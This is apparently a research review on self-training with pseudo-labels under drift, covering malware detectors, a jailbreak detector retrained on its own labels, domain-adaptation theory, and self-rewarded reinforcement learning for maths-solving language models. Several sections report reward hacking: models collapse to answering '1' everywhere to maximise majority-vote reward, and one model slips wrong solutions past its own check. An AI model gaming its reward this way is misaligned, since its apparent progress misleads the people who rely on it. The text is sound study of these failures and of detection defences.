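MORPH and ADAPT keep the original human labels in training and apply different standards to "malware" and "benign" pseudo-labels. MORPH randomly selects "malware" labels with confidence above 0.6 and adds an equal number of "benign" labels, starting with the most confident. This prevents benign samples, which are the majority, from dominating the pseudo-labels. Compared with a fixed network, MORPH cut the false negative rate by 14.78% on Android apps and 5.74% on Windows programs, though a slight self-poisoning effect appeared towards the end of the Android test.

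ADAPT adjusts its thresholds every month. For each class,

new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × base threshold

where the average covers the month's predictions of that class. Suppose the base threshold for malware is 0.70 and λ is 0.5. With an average confidence of 0.80, the new threshold is 0.75. If drift lowers the average to 0.70, the threshold falls to 0.70, which lets less certain malware labels through. On APIGraph, a set of Android apps, the best base thresholds were 0.63 to 0.70 for malware and 0.96 to 0.98 for benign.

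ADAPT also trains on blends of pairs of examples, as Arazo and colleagues did with images, to make its confidence thresholds work better. It replaces some features of each app with values from other apps in the same class, and keeps the altered copy only if the current model still gives it the same label. That check can't catch a wrong pseudo-label if the model makes the same mistake on the original and the altered copy.

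The table gives the average monthly F1 score in percent. Drebin and APIGraph contain Android apps, and BODMAS and EMBER contain Windows programs.

| Method | Drebin | APIGraph | BODMAS | EMBER | PDF files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed XGBoost | 44.9 | 66.5 | 99.2 | 92.3 | 97.9 |
| DroidEvolver++ | 34.7 | 42.3 | 90.8 | 76.9 | 60.8 |
| XGBoost with ADAPT | 57.1 | 73.2 | 99.6 | 93.5 | 98.6 |
| XGBoost retrained on true labels | 68.3 | 85.5 | 99.6 | 93.1 | 99.2 |

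ADAPT improved XGBoost on all five datasets, but on the two Android datasets, where drift was worst, it remained more than ten points behind retraining on true labels. It still missed 56.6% of the malware in Drebin.

On the first six months of APIGraph test data, Alam and colleagues replaced the class-dependent thresholds with the single high threshold for benign apps. This raised a neural network's false negative rate from 21.4% to 25.1%. Removing the blends raised it to 27.8%. Each change altered XGBoost's rate by less than one percentage point.

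The low threshold for malware also causes false alarms. Over the full five and a half years of the APIGraph test, ADAPT cut XGBoost's false negative rate from 42.7% to 22.2%, but raised its false positive rate from 0.97% to 2.26%. Wrong "malware" labels became more common with time, especially after four years. False alarms may still be better than missed malware, since users can complain about a blocked app but can't report malware they haven't noticed.

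A few human labels can help much more. XGBoost scored 81.3% on Drebin when humans labeled the 50 apps it was least certain about each month, and adding ADAPT raised this only to 81.7%. Even without ADAPT, the score is well above the 68.3% for retraining on every true label, so the two experiments must have differed in more than their labels. But XGBoost scored only 62.5% when the 50 apps were chosen at random, so much of the benefit came from how the apps were chosen.

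### A new labelling model every month

Li and Bertino (2025), in *LFreeDA*, avoid passing errors from one month's model to the next by going back to the original human labels each time. Their method has three steps:

1. It trains a new model on labelled old programs and unlabelled new ones. The model learns features that look alike in both sets but still separate the classes, and then labels the new programs.
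2. It keeps a label only if the model's confidence is at least 95% and the program isn't an outlier among programs with the same label.
3. It trains a separate detector on the human labels and the remaining pseudo-labels.

They tested it on Windows malware from 2024, using human labels for March to May and adapting each month from July to November. Each month, between 27% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before. The filter kept 61% of the pseudo-labels and raised their average accuracy from 79.8% to 88.2%. For every 100 programs, it therefore removed about 13 wrong labels and 26 right ones.

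Li and Bertino defend this exchange by arguing that confident wrong labels do more damage than missing ones. Their results are consistent with that but don't test it directly, because the final step changes the detector as well as the labels. The labelling model takes each program's bytes as input in the form of a greyscale image, whereas the best final detector uses a graph of the paths the program can take when it runs. That detector reached 82% accuracy, 7.6 to 12.6 points above models without adaptation and 2.8 to 4 points below models trained on true labels. The benign files had no dates, so the test covered drift in malware only.

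The method did much worse at sorting programs into seven malware families and a benign class, with an accuracy of 52.9%. Some families had only a few dozen unlabelled examples. An earlier method did better with ten human labels per class. After filtering, 77% of the pseudo-labels were right, but they were still least accurate for the classes that the labelling model had predicted poorly. The outlier test may also miss a compact new family that the model has labelled benign, because its members have many close neighbours with the same wrong label.

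### A jailbreak detector that kept up

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) report a much better result in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. They trained a detector on human-labelled requests from the first month of a ten-month dataset. Every week after that, the latest detector labelled the new requests, and they trained the next one on all the data so far. They compared this method with a fixed detector and with one retrained each week on true labels.

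The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks each detector caught at a given false positive rate (the share of benign requests it flagged).

| First human labels | Retraining | False positive rate | Fixed | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 95.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| One month | Weekly | 1% | 98.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
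| One week | Weekly | 1% | 98.0 | 97.5 | 99.8 |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5 | 95.6 | 99.8 |
| One week | Monthly | 1% | 98.0 | 96.7 | 99.8 |

With a month of human labels, self-training cut missed attacks from 42 to 3 per 1,000 at the strictest setting. It matched retraining on true labels without any further human labels.

With only one week of human labels, the self-trained detector caught slightly fewer attacks than one that was never retrained at a false positive rate of 1%, but more at 0.3%. Allowing more false alarms helped the fixed detector catch another 2.5% of attacks, but the self-trained one only another 0.2%. Self-training had probably led the detector to score the attacks it missed as clearly benign, so a looser threshold still didn't catch them. The self-trained detector also couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%.

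Retraining less often made the detector that started with one week of labels worse. But with a month of initial labels, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining on the last month of data, so better initial labels seem to make the timing of retraining matter less.

Piet and colleagues also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the half of the requests the detector was least certain about. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, just below the fixed detector's 98.0%. Uncertain examples are useful when a person labels them, as in the Drebin test, but they are the ones the detector is most likely to mislabel. Retraining only on them also leaves out the confident labels that could offset the errors.

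The effect of self-training also depended on the type of model. It raised a smaller language model's detection rate from 93.5% to 94.6%, but lowered the larger model's rate from 96.4% to 95.6% when only the final classification layer was trained. That layer reached 99.9% with true labels, so it could learn the task, and the pseudo-labels must have limited its performance.

The main result is solid because Piet and colleagues repeated that experiment ten times. They ran the other experiments once, and the fixed detector's rate had a margin of error of two points, so the small differences around 98% could be due to chance. They attribute the success to slow drift, which kept the detector's labels almost identical to the true ones.

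### Why a detector can follow slow drift

Suppose a detector gives each program a score, with benign programs at −3 and malware at 3. The boundary is halfway, at 0. Malware authors then change their programs so that malware's score falls by 1 each month. After a month it is 2, still on the malware side, so all the pseudo-labels are right, and retraining moves the boundary to −0.5. By the fourth month malware scores −1, but the boundary has moved to −1.5, so the detector still catches all of it.

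If the malware jumps from 3 to −1 in one month, the original boundary at 0 puts all of it on the benign side. Every pseudo-label is then "benign", so retraining on these labels cannot correct the boundary.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version of this. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes the procedure as

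hₜ = the classifier f that minimises Σ ℓ(f(x), hₜ₋₁(x))

where hₜ is the classifier after step t, ℓ is the loss and the sum runs over the new unlabelled inputs x. True labels enter only through the first classifier, h₀.

The theorem covers linear classifiers with scores w·x + b, where the length of w is at most R. They try to keep every input at least 1/R from the boundary, a distance called the margin. An input's loss is 0 if it is on the right side by at least the margin and 1 if it is on the wrong side, with values in between for inputs inside the margin. Let L be the average loss before a shift, and let ρ be the furthest that any input moves. If ρ is less than 1/R, then

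loss after retraining ≤ 2L / (1 − ρR) + α* + sampling error

where α* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier could achieve on the new data. The sampling error shrinks as the number of new inputs grows.

The first term comes from counting wrong pseudo-labels. Moving an input by ρ changes its score by at most ρR, so the old classifier can mislabel the moved input only if its loss on the original was at least 1 − ρR. The share of wrong labels is therefore at most L / (1 − ρR). The factor of 2 appears because a wrong label can raise the measured loss of the best classifier and lower that of a bad one.

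If L is 1%, the first term is 2.5% when each shift covers a fifth of the margin and 20% when each shift covers nine tenths of it. Once a shift reaches the full margin, the theorem gives no guarantee. Kumar and colleagues construct a case where a classifier that starts with no loss gets every label wrong after two small shifts, and self-training directly on the final data doesn't help.

The quality of the first labels matters because errors can multiply. In the worst case, the loss can double every two steps even with unlimited unlabelled data, so a 1% loss could reach 50% within 14 steps. If the classes are fully separable and the first classifier has no loss, the loss stays at zero. This dependence on the first classifier fits the difference between a week and a month of human labels in the jailbreak tests. However, the bound is too loose to predict the detection rates there, because it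 would exceed 100% after dozens of weekly updates.

In a test on real photographs, self-training worked better in small steps. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell male from female students in American school portraits taken from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on new portraits from those years but only 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised this to 77%, while working through the years in between raised it to 84%.

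LFreeDA gives up this advantage. It starts from the same old human labels each month, so it avoids inheriting errors from earlier months, but the gap between the labeled samples and the new ones widens each time. The 2024 test covered only a few months, so it doesn't show how long the method would keep working without new human labels.

The theorem also requires individual examples, not just averages, to change gradually. Kumar and colleagues found that gradual self-training didn't help when they slowly mixed more target images into the source data. The mixture changes slowly, but each new image is still far from the old ones. A new malware family can arrive in the same way, starting with a few apps and spreading over several months. Alam and colleagues measured a steady increase in the overall distance between old and new Android data. That doesn't rule out sudden jumps by individual families,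 and Haque and colleagues describe malware drift as often abrupt.

A detector can still learn a new family if it recognises some of its members. In the MORPH study, Alam and colleagues suggest this is one reason self-training worked better on the Windows data, which had about 100 times as much malware per month as the Android data and so more variants of each family. If the detector labels every member benign, they see no way for it to adapt without human labels.

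People can also cause harmful drift on purpose. Because the detector trains on the inputs it receives, anyone who can submit inputs may be able to mislead its next version. The ADAPT study notes that some training methods tolerate random label errors, but defending against deliberately chosen examples remains an open problem. The jailbreak result doesn't test such deliberate attacks, since Piet and colleagues assume attackers don't know about the detector.

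## Language models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answer

When a language model solves the same maths problem many times, its most common answer tends to be right more often than a single attempt. The model can therefore train itself without true answers, by learning to give its most common answer on every attempt. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, self-rewarded training (SRT). Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which another group developed at about the same time, applies the same idea to the test problems.

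The distribution shift here is in problem difficulty. The majority answer is reliable on problems the model can mostly solve, but self-training would be most useful on harder ones. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the majority answer was wrong on three sets of maths problems and found that the error rate rose sharply with difficulty.

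### From votes to rewards

SRT repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and the algorithm reads the final answer from each solution.
2. The commonest answer to each problem becomes its pseudo-label.
3. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the solutions with above-average rewards more probable, and the updated model goes back to step 1.

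Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12. Of the model's 32 solutions, ten end in 15, eight end in 12, and the other 14 end in various other answers. The pseudo-label is 15, although it has less than a third of the votes. SRT scores each solution by taking its reward and subtracting the average reward of the other 31. A solution that ends in 15 scores 1 − 9/31 = 0.71. Every other solution scores 0 − 10/31 = −0.32, including the eight right ones.

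*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) derives the ideal update for this reward when a penalty of strength β limits how far the model can move in one round. The update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β) and shrinks the probabilities of all other answers by the same proportion. Real updates are smaller. The table shows the expected number of votes out of 32 if each round multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the answer 15 wins every vote.

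| Updates so far | Wrong answer, 15 | Right answer, 12 | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 13.0 | 6.9 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 19.4 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 24.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 29.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

After eight updates, the right answer's share fell from 25% to 3%. If the right answer had started with the ten votes, the same eight updates would have raised its share from 31% to 92%.

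In a fresh batch of 32 solutions from the original model, 12 would get more votes than 15 about 28% of the time by luck. With 320 solutions, this would happen only about 6% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this sampling error from a majority that would be wrong however many solutions the model wrote. More samples make the vote more stable, but when the model's most probable answer is wrong, they also make that answer more likely to become the label.

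### Full reward for one answer to everything

A short proof shows that a model can earn the maximum reward without solving anything:

- No solution can earn more than 1.
- If the model answers "1" to every problem, "1" wins every vote, so every solution earns 1.

A model would earn the same reward if it always gave the right answer, or if it gave a different wrong answer to each problem but repeated that answer in every sample. The outcome therefore depends on which of these behaviors the model learns most easily. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that, on hard problems, learning to give consistent answers is easier than learning to solve the problems.

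The vote can't restore a collapsed model. When all 32 solutions agree, each one's reward equals the average, so each scores zero and the vote no longer changes the model. Only a small penalty that SRT applies when the model drifts from its original version still affects training.

### Early gains, then a template

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems. One had 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, and another had 919 from past years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The hardest, DAPO, had 17,398 problems, mostly from a website for competition training. They tested the model on other competition problems and compared SRT with reinforcement learning on the true answers.

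With each training set, SRT's peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's. With MATH and AIME, SRT did about as well as training on the true answers. With DAPO, it did as well at first, but peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at around 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached. Its accuracy then fell sharply, while training on true answers continued to improve the model.

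The model's reward jumped as its accuracy fell. By step 1,200, it responded to every problem with a few incoherent words or symbols and the final answer "1". A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. On the MATH problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy collapsed later, when training went beyond two passes through them.

To test whether difficulty mattered, Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO. They chose the problems either by how often the original model got them right or by how many votes its most common answer received. Only the first method needs true answers. With either method, the model didn't collapse in three passes, and its accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained on all of DAPO with true answers. The average reward quickly reached about 0.9, so the model had little to gain from more agreement. Shafayat and colleagues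 acknowledge that longer training could still cause a collapse.

Stopping in time also works. True answers for 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, were enough to identify a good stopping point.

### The same errors without the feedback

In another experiment, Shafayat and colleagues separated the effect of wrong labels from the effect of feedback. They had the original model vote once on every problem, then trained it on the winning answers as fixed labels. Training remained stable, and accuracy was comparable to SRT's best.

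The fixed labels contained the original model's wrong majority answers, which are the errors SRT starts with. Those errors alone therefore didn't cause the collapse; the labels also had to change as the model changed.

With fixed labels, a model that answers "1" to every problem earns a reward only on problems whose stored label is "1". If the labels are updated by majority vote, answering "1" more often also makes "1" the label on more problems, so the same answer earns more reward in the next round. Once "1" is the label on every problem, always answering "1" earns the maximum reward.

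Fixed labels also kept the speech recognisers stable, though not always the object detectors. Fixed labels don't correct existing errors, so the model still learns the wrong answer when a problem's stored label is wrong.

### Five rewards with the same pattern

He and colleagues tested whether the failure was specific to voting. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that the model can compute without true answers. One was the majority vote, and the other four rewarded confidence within a single solution, much as entropy minimisation does in image models. All five improved the model at first and then made it worse. The researchers tuned four training settings for each reward, and nearly every combination eventually failed. The model trained with the majority vote collapsed after about 1,000 steps, even with the most stable settings they found.

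The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the words in a solution, so every extra word lowered the reward and the solutions became too short. Two others used average uncertainty per word, which the model reduced by repeating itself. The majority vote and a measure of how far each prediction was from uniform led to a slower decline.

He and colleagues also prove that if the winning answer to a problem never changes, its probability converges to 1. This explains how the model can converge on a wrong answer to one problem, as in the table above, but not how it comes to answer "1" to all of them. If no winning answer ever changed, the model's accuracy would settle at the accuracy of its original majority votes, which is usually higher than its starting accuracy. Accuracy can fall below its starting level only if some right answers that used to win stop winning.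 This can happen because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on some problems can change the winning answers to others.

Whether the model collapses also depends on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 problems, its output distribution moved only about half as far from the original as with 512. They suggest that the model can memorise a few answers without changing how it handles other problems. Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar result when training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, but the answers differed between problems and accuracy remained high.

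Another test shows that the precision of the labels can matter little on such a small set. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the original model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, every pseudo-label was wrong, but the model's accuracy had improved on two sets of problems it hadn't trained on. It must have learned something other than the answers, perhaps the expected format, which earlier work had proposed as the source of the early gains.

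How many training steps a model takes to collapse depends on the starting model. He et al. used settings chosen to speed up the failure and found that seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to reach the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct. The models that took longer also gained more from training on true answers. The studies in this section used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the step counts may not apply to much larger ones.

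### Agreement without accuracy

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and tested it on the same problems. Almost all the pseudo-labels were wrong throughout training. The average share of solutions that agreed with the majority answer still rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

The absolute loss was tiny because the original model got only 0.8% of its attempts right. The result doesn't contradict He and colleagues' finding that small sets are safe, because Wang and colleagues tested the model on the problems whose wrong answers it had just learned, whereas He and colleagues tested it on other problems.

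Wang and colleagues also found a larger loss on 1,351 maths questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, where TTRL lowered the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%. They tried five models on six tests, and TTRL collapsed in three of the 30 combinations. RENT, a method that rewards low entropy, collapsed in eleven.

Average accuracy can also rise while the model loses some of its right answers. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems during TTRL and report that 44.5% were solvable from the start and remained so. Another 21.6% were solvable at first but became less so, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. They also report that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of the problems in MATH-500 and newly solved 0.2%.

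The figures for Llama are inconsistent. Lin and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 63 percentage points on the problems that got worse. If more than half of the problems got worse, overall accuracy should have dropped by about 34 points, but they report that it rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The extent of the loss is therefore unclear.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, give simpler evidence that right answers disappear. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with TTRL on AIME 2025 and tested it on AMC, a somewhat easier set of competition problems. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 23.2% to 27.3%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 67.5% to 54.2%. The model had become more consistent but no longer found some answers it used to find occasionally.

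Lin and colleagues also looked at when right answers disappear. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama got worse at or never solved, the right answer received about 58% of the votes near the start of training and almost none in the final third. Choosing problems by their poor outcome guarantees some decline, but the high starting figure shows that many of the early labels were right. As a warning sign that needs no true answers, the researchers propose the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one step to the next. In most of their tests, this share rose early in training and then dropped before accuracy fell.

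### Giving no label when the vote is weak

In Yan and colleagues' method, selective-complementary reinforcement learning (SCRL), the leading answer becomes a pseudo-label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 32 solutions, that means at least 12 votes and a lead of at least five. In the earlier example, the answer 15 has ten votes and a lead of two, so it does not become a pseudo-label.

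A weak majority can do extra harm because of how TTRL scales its updates. TTRL divides the rewards for each problem by their standard deviation, so if a share f of the solutions match the label, each of them gets a score of √((1 − f)/f). The score is 0.33 when 90% match and 1.73 when only 25% do. Each matching solution has a stronger effect when the majority is weak, even though the label is then more likely to be wrong.

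SCRL also gives negative labels, which mark an answer as wrong if it gets less than 12.5% of the votes and the model's uncertainty when writing those solutions was at least average. These labels are easier to get right, because most rare answers are wrong. On AMC, they were almost always correct. However, lowering the probability of one answer raises the others, and in a simple softmax over answers, the most popular ones gain the most. Negative labels therefore still favour a popular wrong answer, though less directly than rewarding it does.

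Yan and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. These results and their TTRL result allow a direct comparison between a doubtful label and no label. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy in percent.

| When the vote is weak | Negative labels | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 1.9 | 23.2 |
| Use the leading answer (TTRL) | no | 2.6 | 39.4 |
| Abstain | no | 1.2 | 37.7 |
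| Use the leading answer | yes | 3.9 | 41.8 |
| Abstain (full SCRL) | yes | 8.4 | 41.5 |

With negative labels, abstaining more than doubled accuracy on AIME 2025 but made almost no difference on AMC. This makes sense if weak majorities are usually wrong on the harder problems but often right on the easier ones, where abstaining also discards useful labels. The AIME gain was only 4.5 points, though, which on a 30-problem test is equivalent to reliably solving between one and two more problems.

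Without negative labels, the model that abstained did worse than TTRL on both tests, and worse on AIME 2025 than before training. The comparison with TTRL is less direct because SCRL and TTRL also differ in how they set the size of the reward.

The version without negative labels may also have trained on unlabelled problems. SCRL's reward includes a small penalty for uncertain solutions. If a problem has no positive or negative labels, only this penalty separates its solutions, and dividing the rewards by their spread makes its effect as large as a label's would be. If Yan and colleagues kept the penalty in this test, they were in effect training the model to minimise entropy on those problems. The poor result may therefore be due more to the penalty than to the missing labels.

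Abstaining can also leave a model with too little to learn from. On Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, the same model scored 29.5% with SCRL and 31.6% with TTRL. Yan and colleagues think the model's answers varied too much for the strict threshold, partly because it wrote the right answer in different forms or with different rounding, which split the vote. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, TTRL peaked at 14.5% on Minerva before getting worse, while SCRL reached 41.6%.

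A vote threshold can't filter out a wrong answer that is already popular. If the wrong answer 15 had started with 20 of the 32 votes, SCRL would have rewarded it. To address this, Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, sometimes skips problems whose winning answer used to change often but now has a strong majority, because the model may have settled on a wrong answer. It skips at most a quarter of the problems in each step.

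Adding only this rule to TTRL, without the rest of TTRL-Guard, raised average accuracy over four tests from 24.1% to 26.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 42.3% to 43.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.0% for Qwen3-4B. Accuracy improved in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The gains are modest, but they suggest that skipping a suspicious label is usually better than training on it, even when the majority is strong.

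### Checking the answer with a tool

To replace a wrong label with the right one, the algorithm needs evidence other than the vote. Liao and colleagues get this evidence by running code. In their method, T³RL, a verifier language model turns each solution's calculations into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra votes.

Suppose a verified solution counts as three votes and any other solution counts as one. In the earlier example, if six of the eight right solutions and one of the ten wrong ones pass the check, the right answer, 12, gets 2 + 6 × 3 = 20 votes, and the wrong answer, 15, gets 9 + 3 = 12 votes. The right answer becomes the pseudo-label although fewer solutions reached it.

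T³RL had a higher average accuracy than TTRL for all five models on all three tests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had the largest relative gain, from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024. On MATH-500, the same model improved only from 73.0% to 74.6%, which is within the variation between runs. Its gain was 0.2 points on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale and 2.0 points on the hardest, where checking should help most because the majority answer is more often wrong.

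The check is best at catching calculation mistakes. If a solution is based on a misreading of the problem and the verifier copies that misreading into its program, the code will confirm the wrong answer. All solutions based on the same misreading could then get extra votes.

He and colleagues had a model check its own answers, without an external tool, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution can be difficult, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. The model received a reward when it judged its own solution correct. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model found ways to get wrong solutions past its own check. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved continued to rise. Self-checking worked much better than rewarding low entropy, but the result depended on the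 wording of the request to check. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned successfully with only one of two wordings, while a version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.
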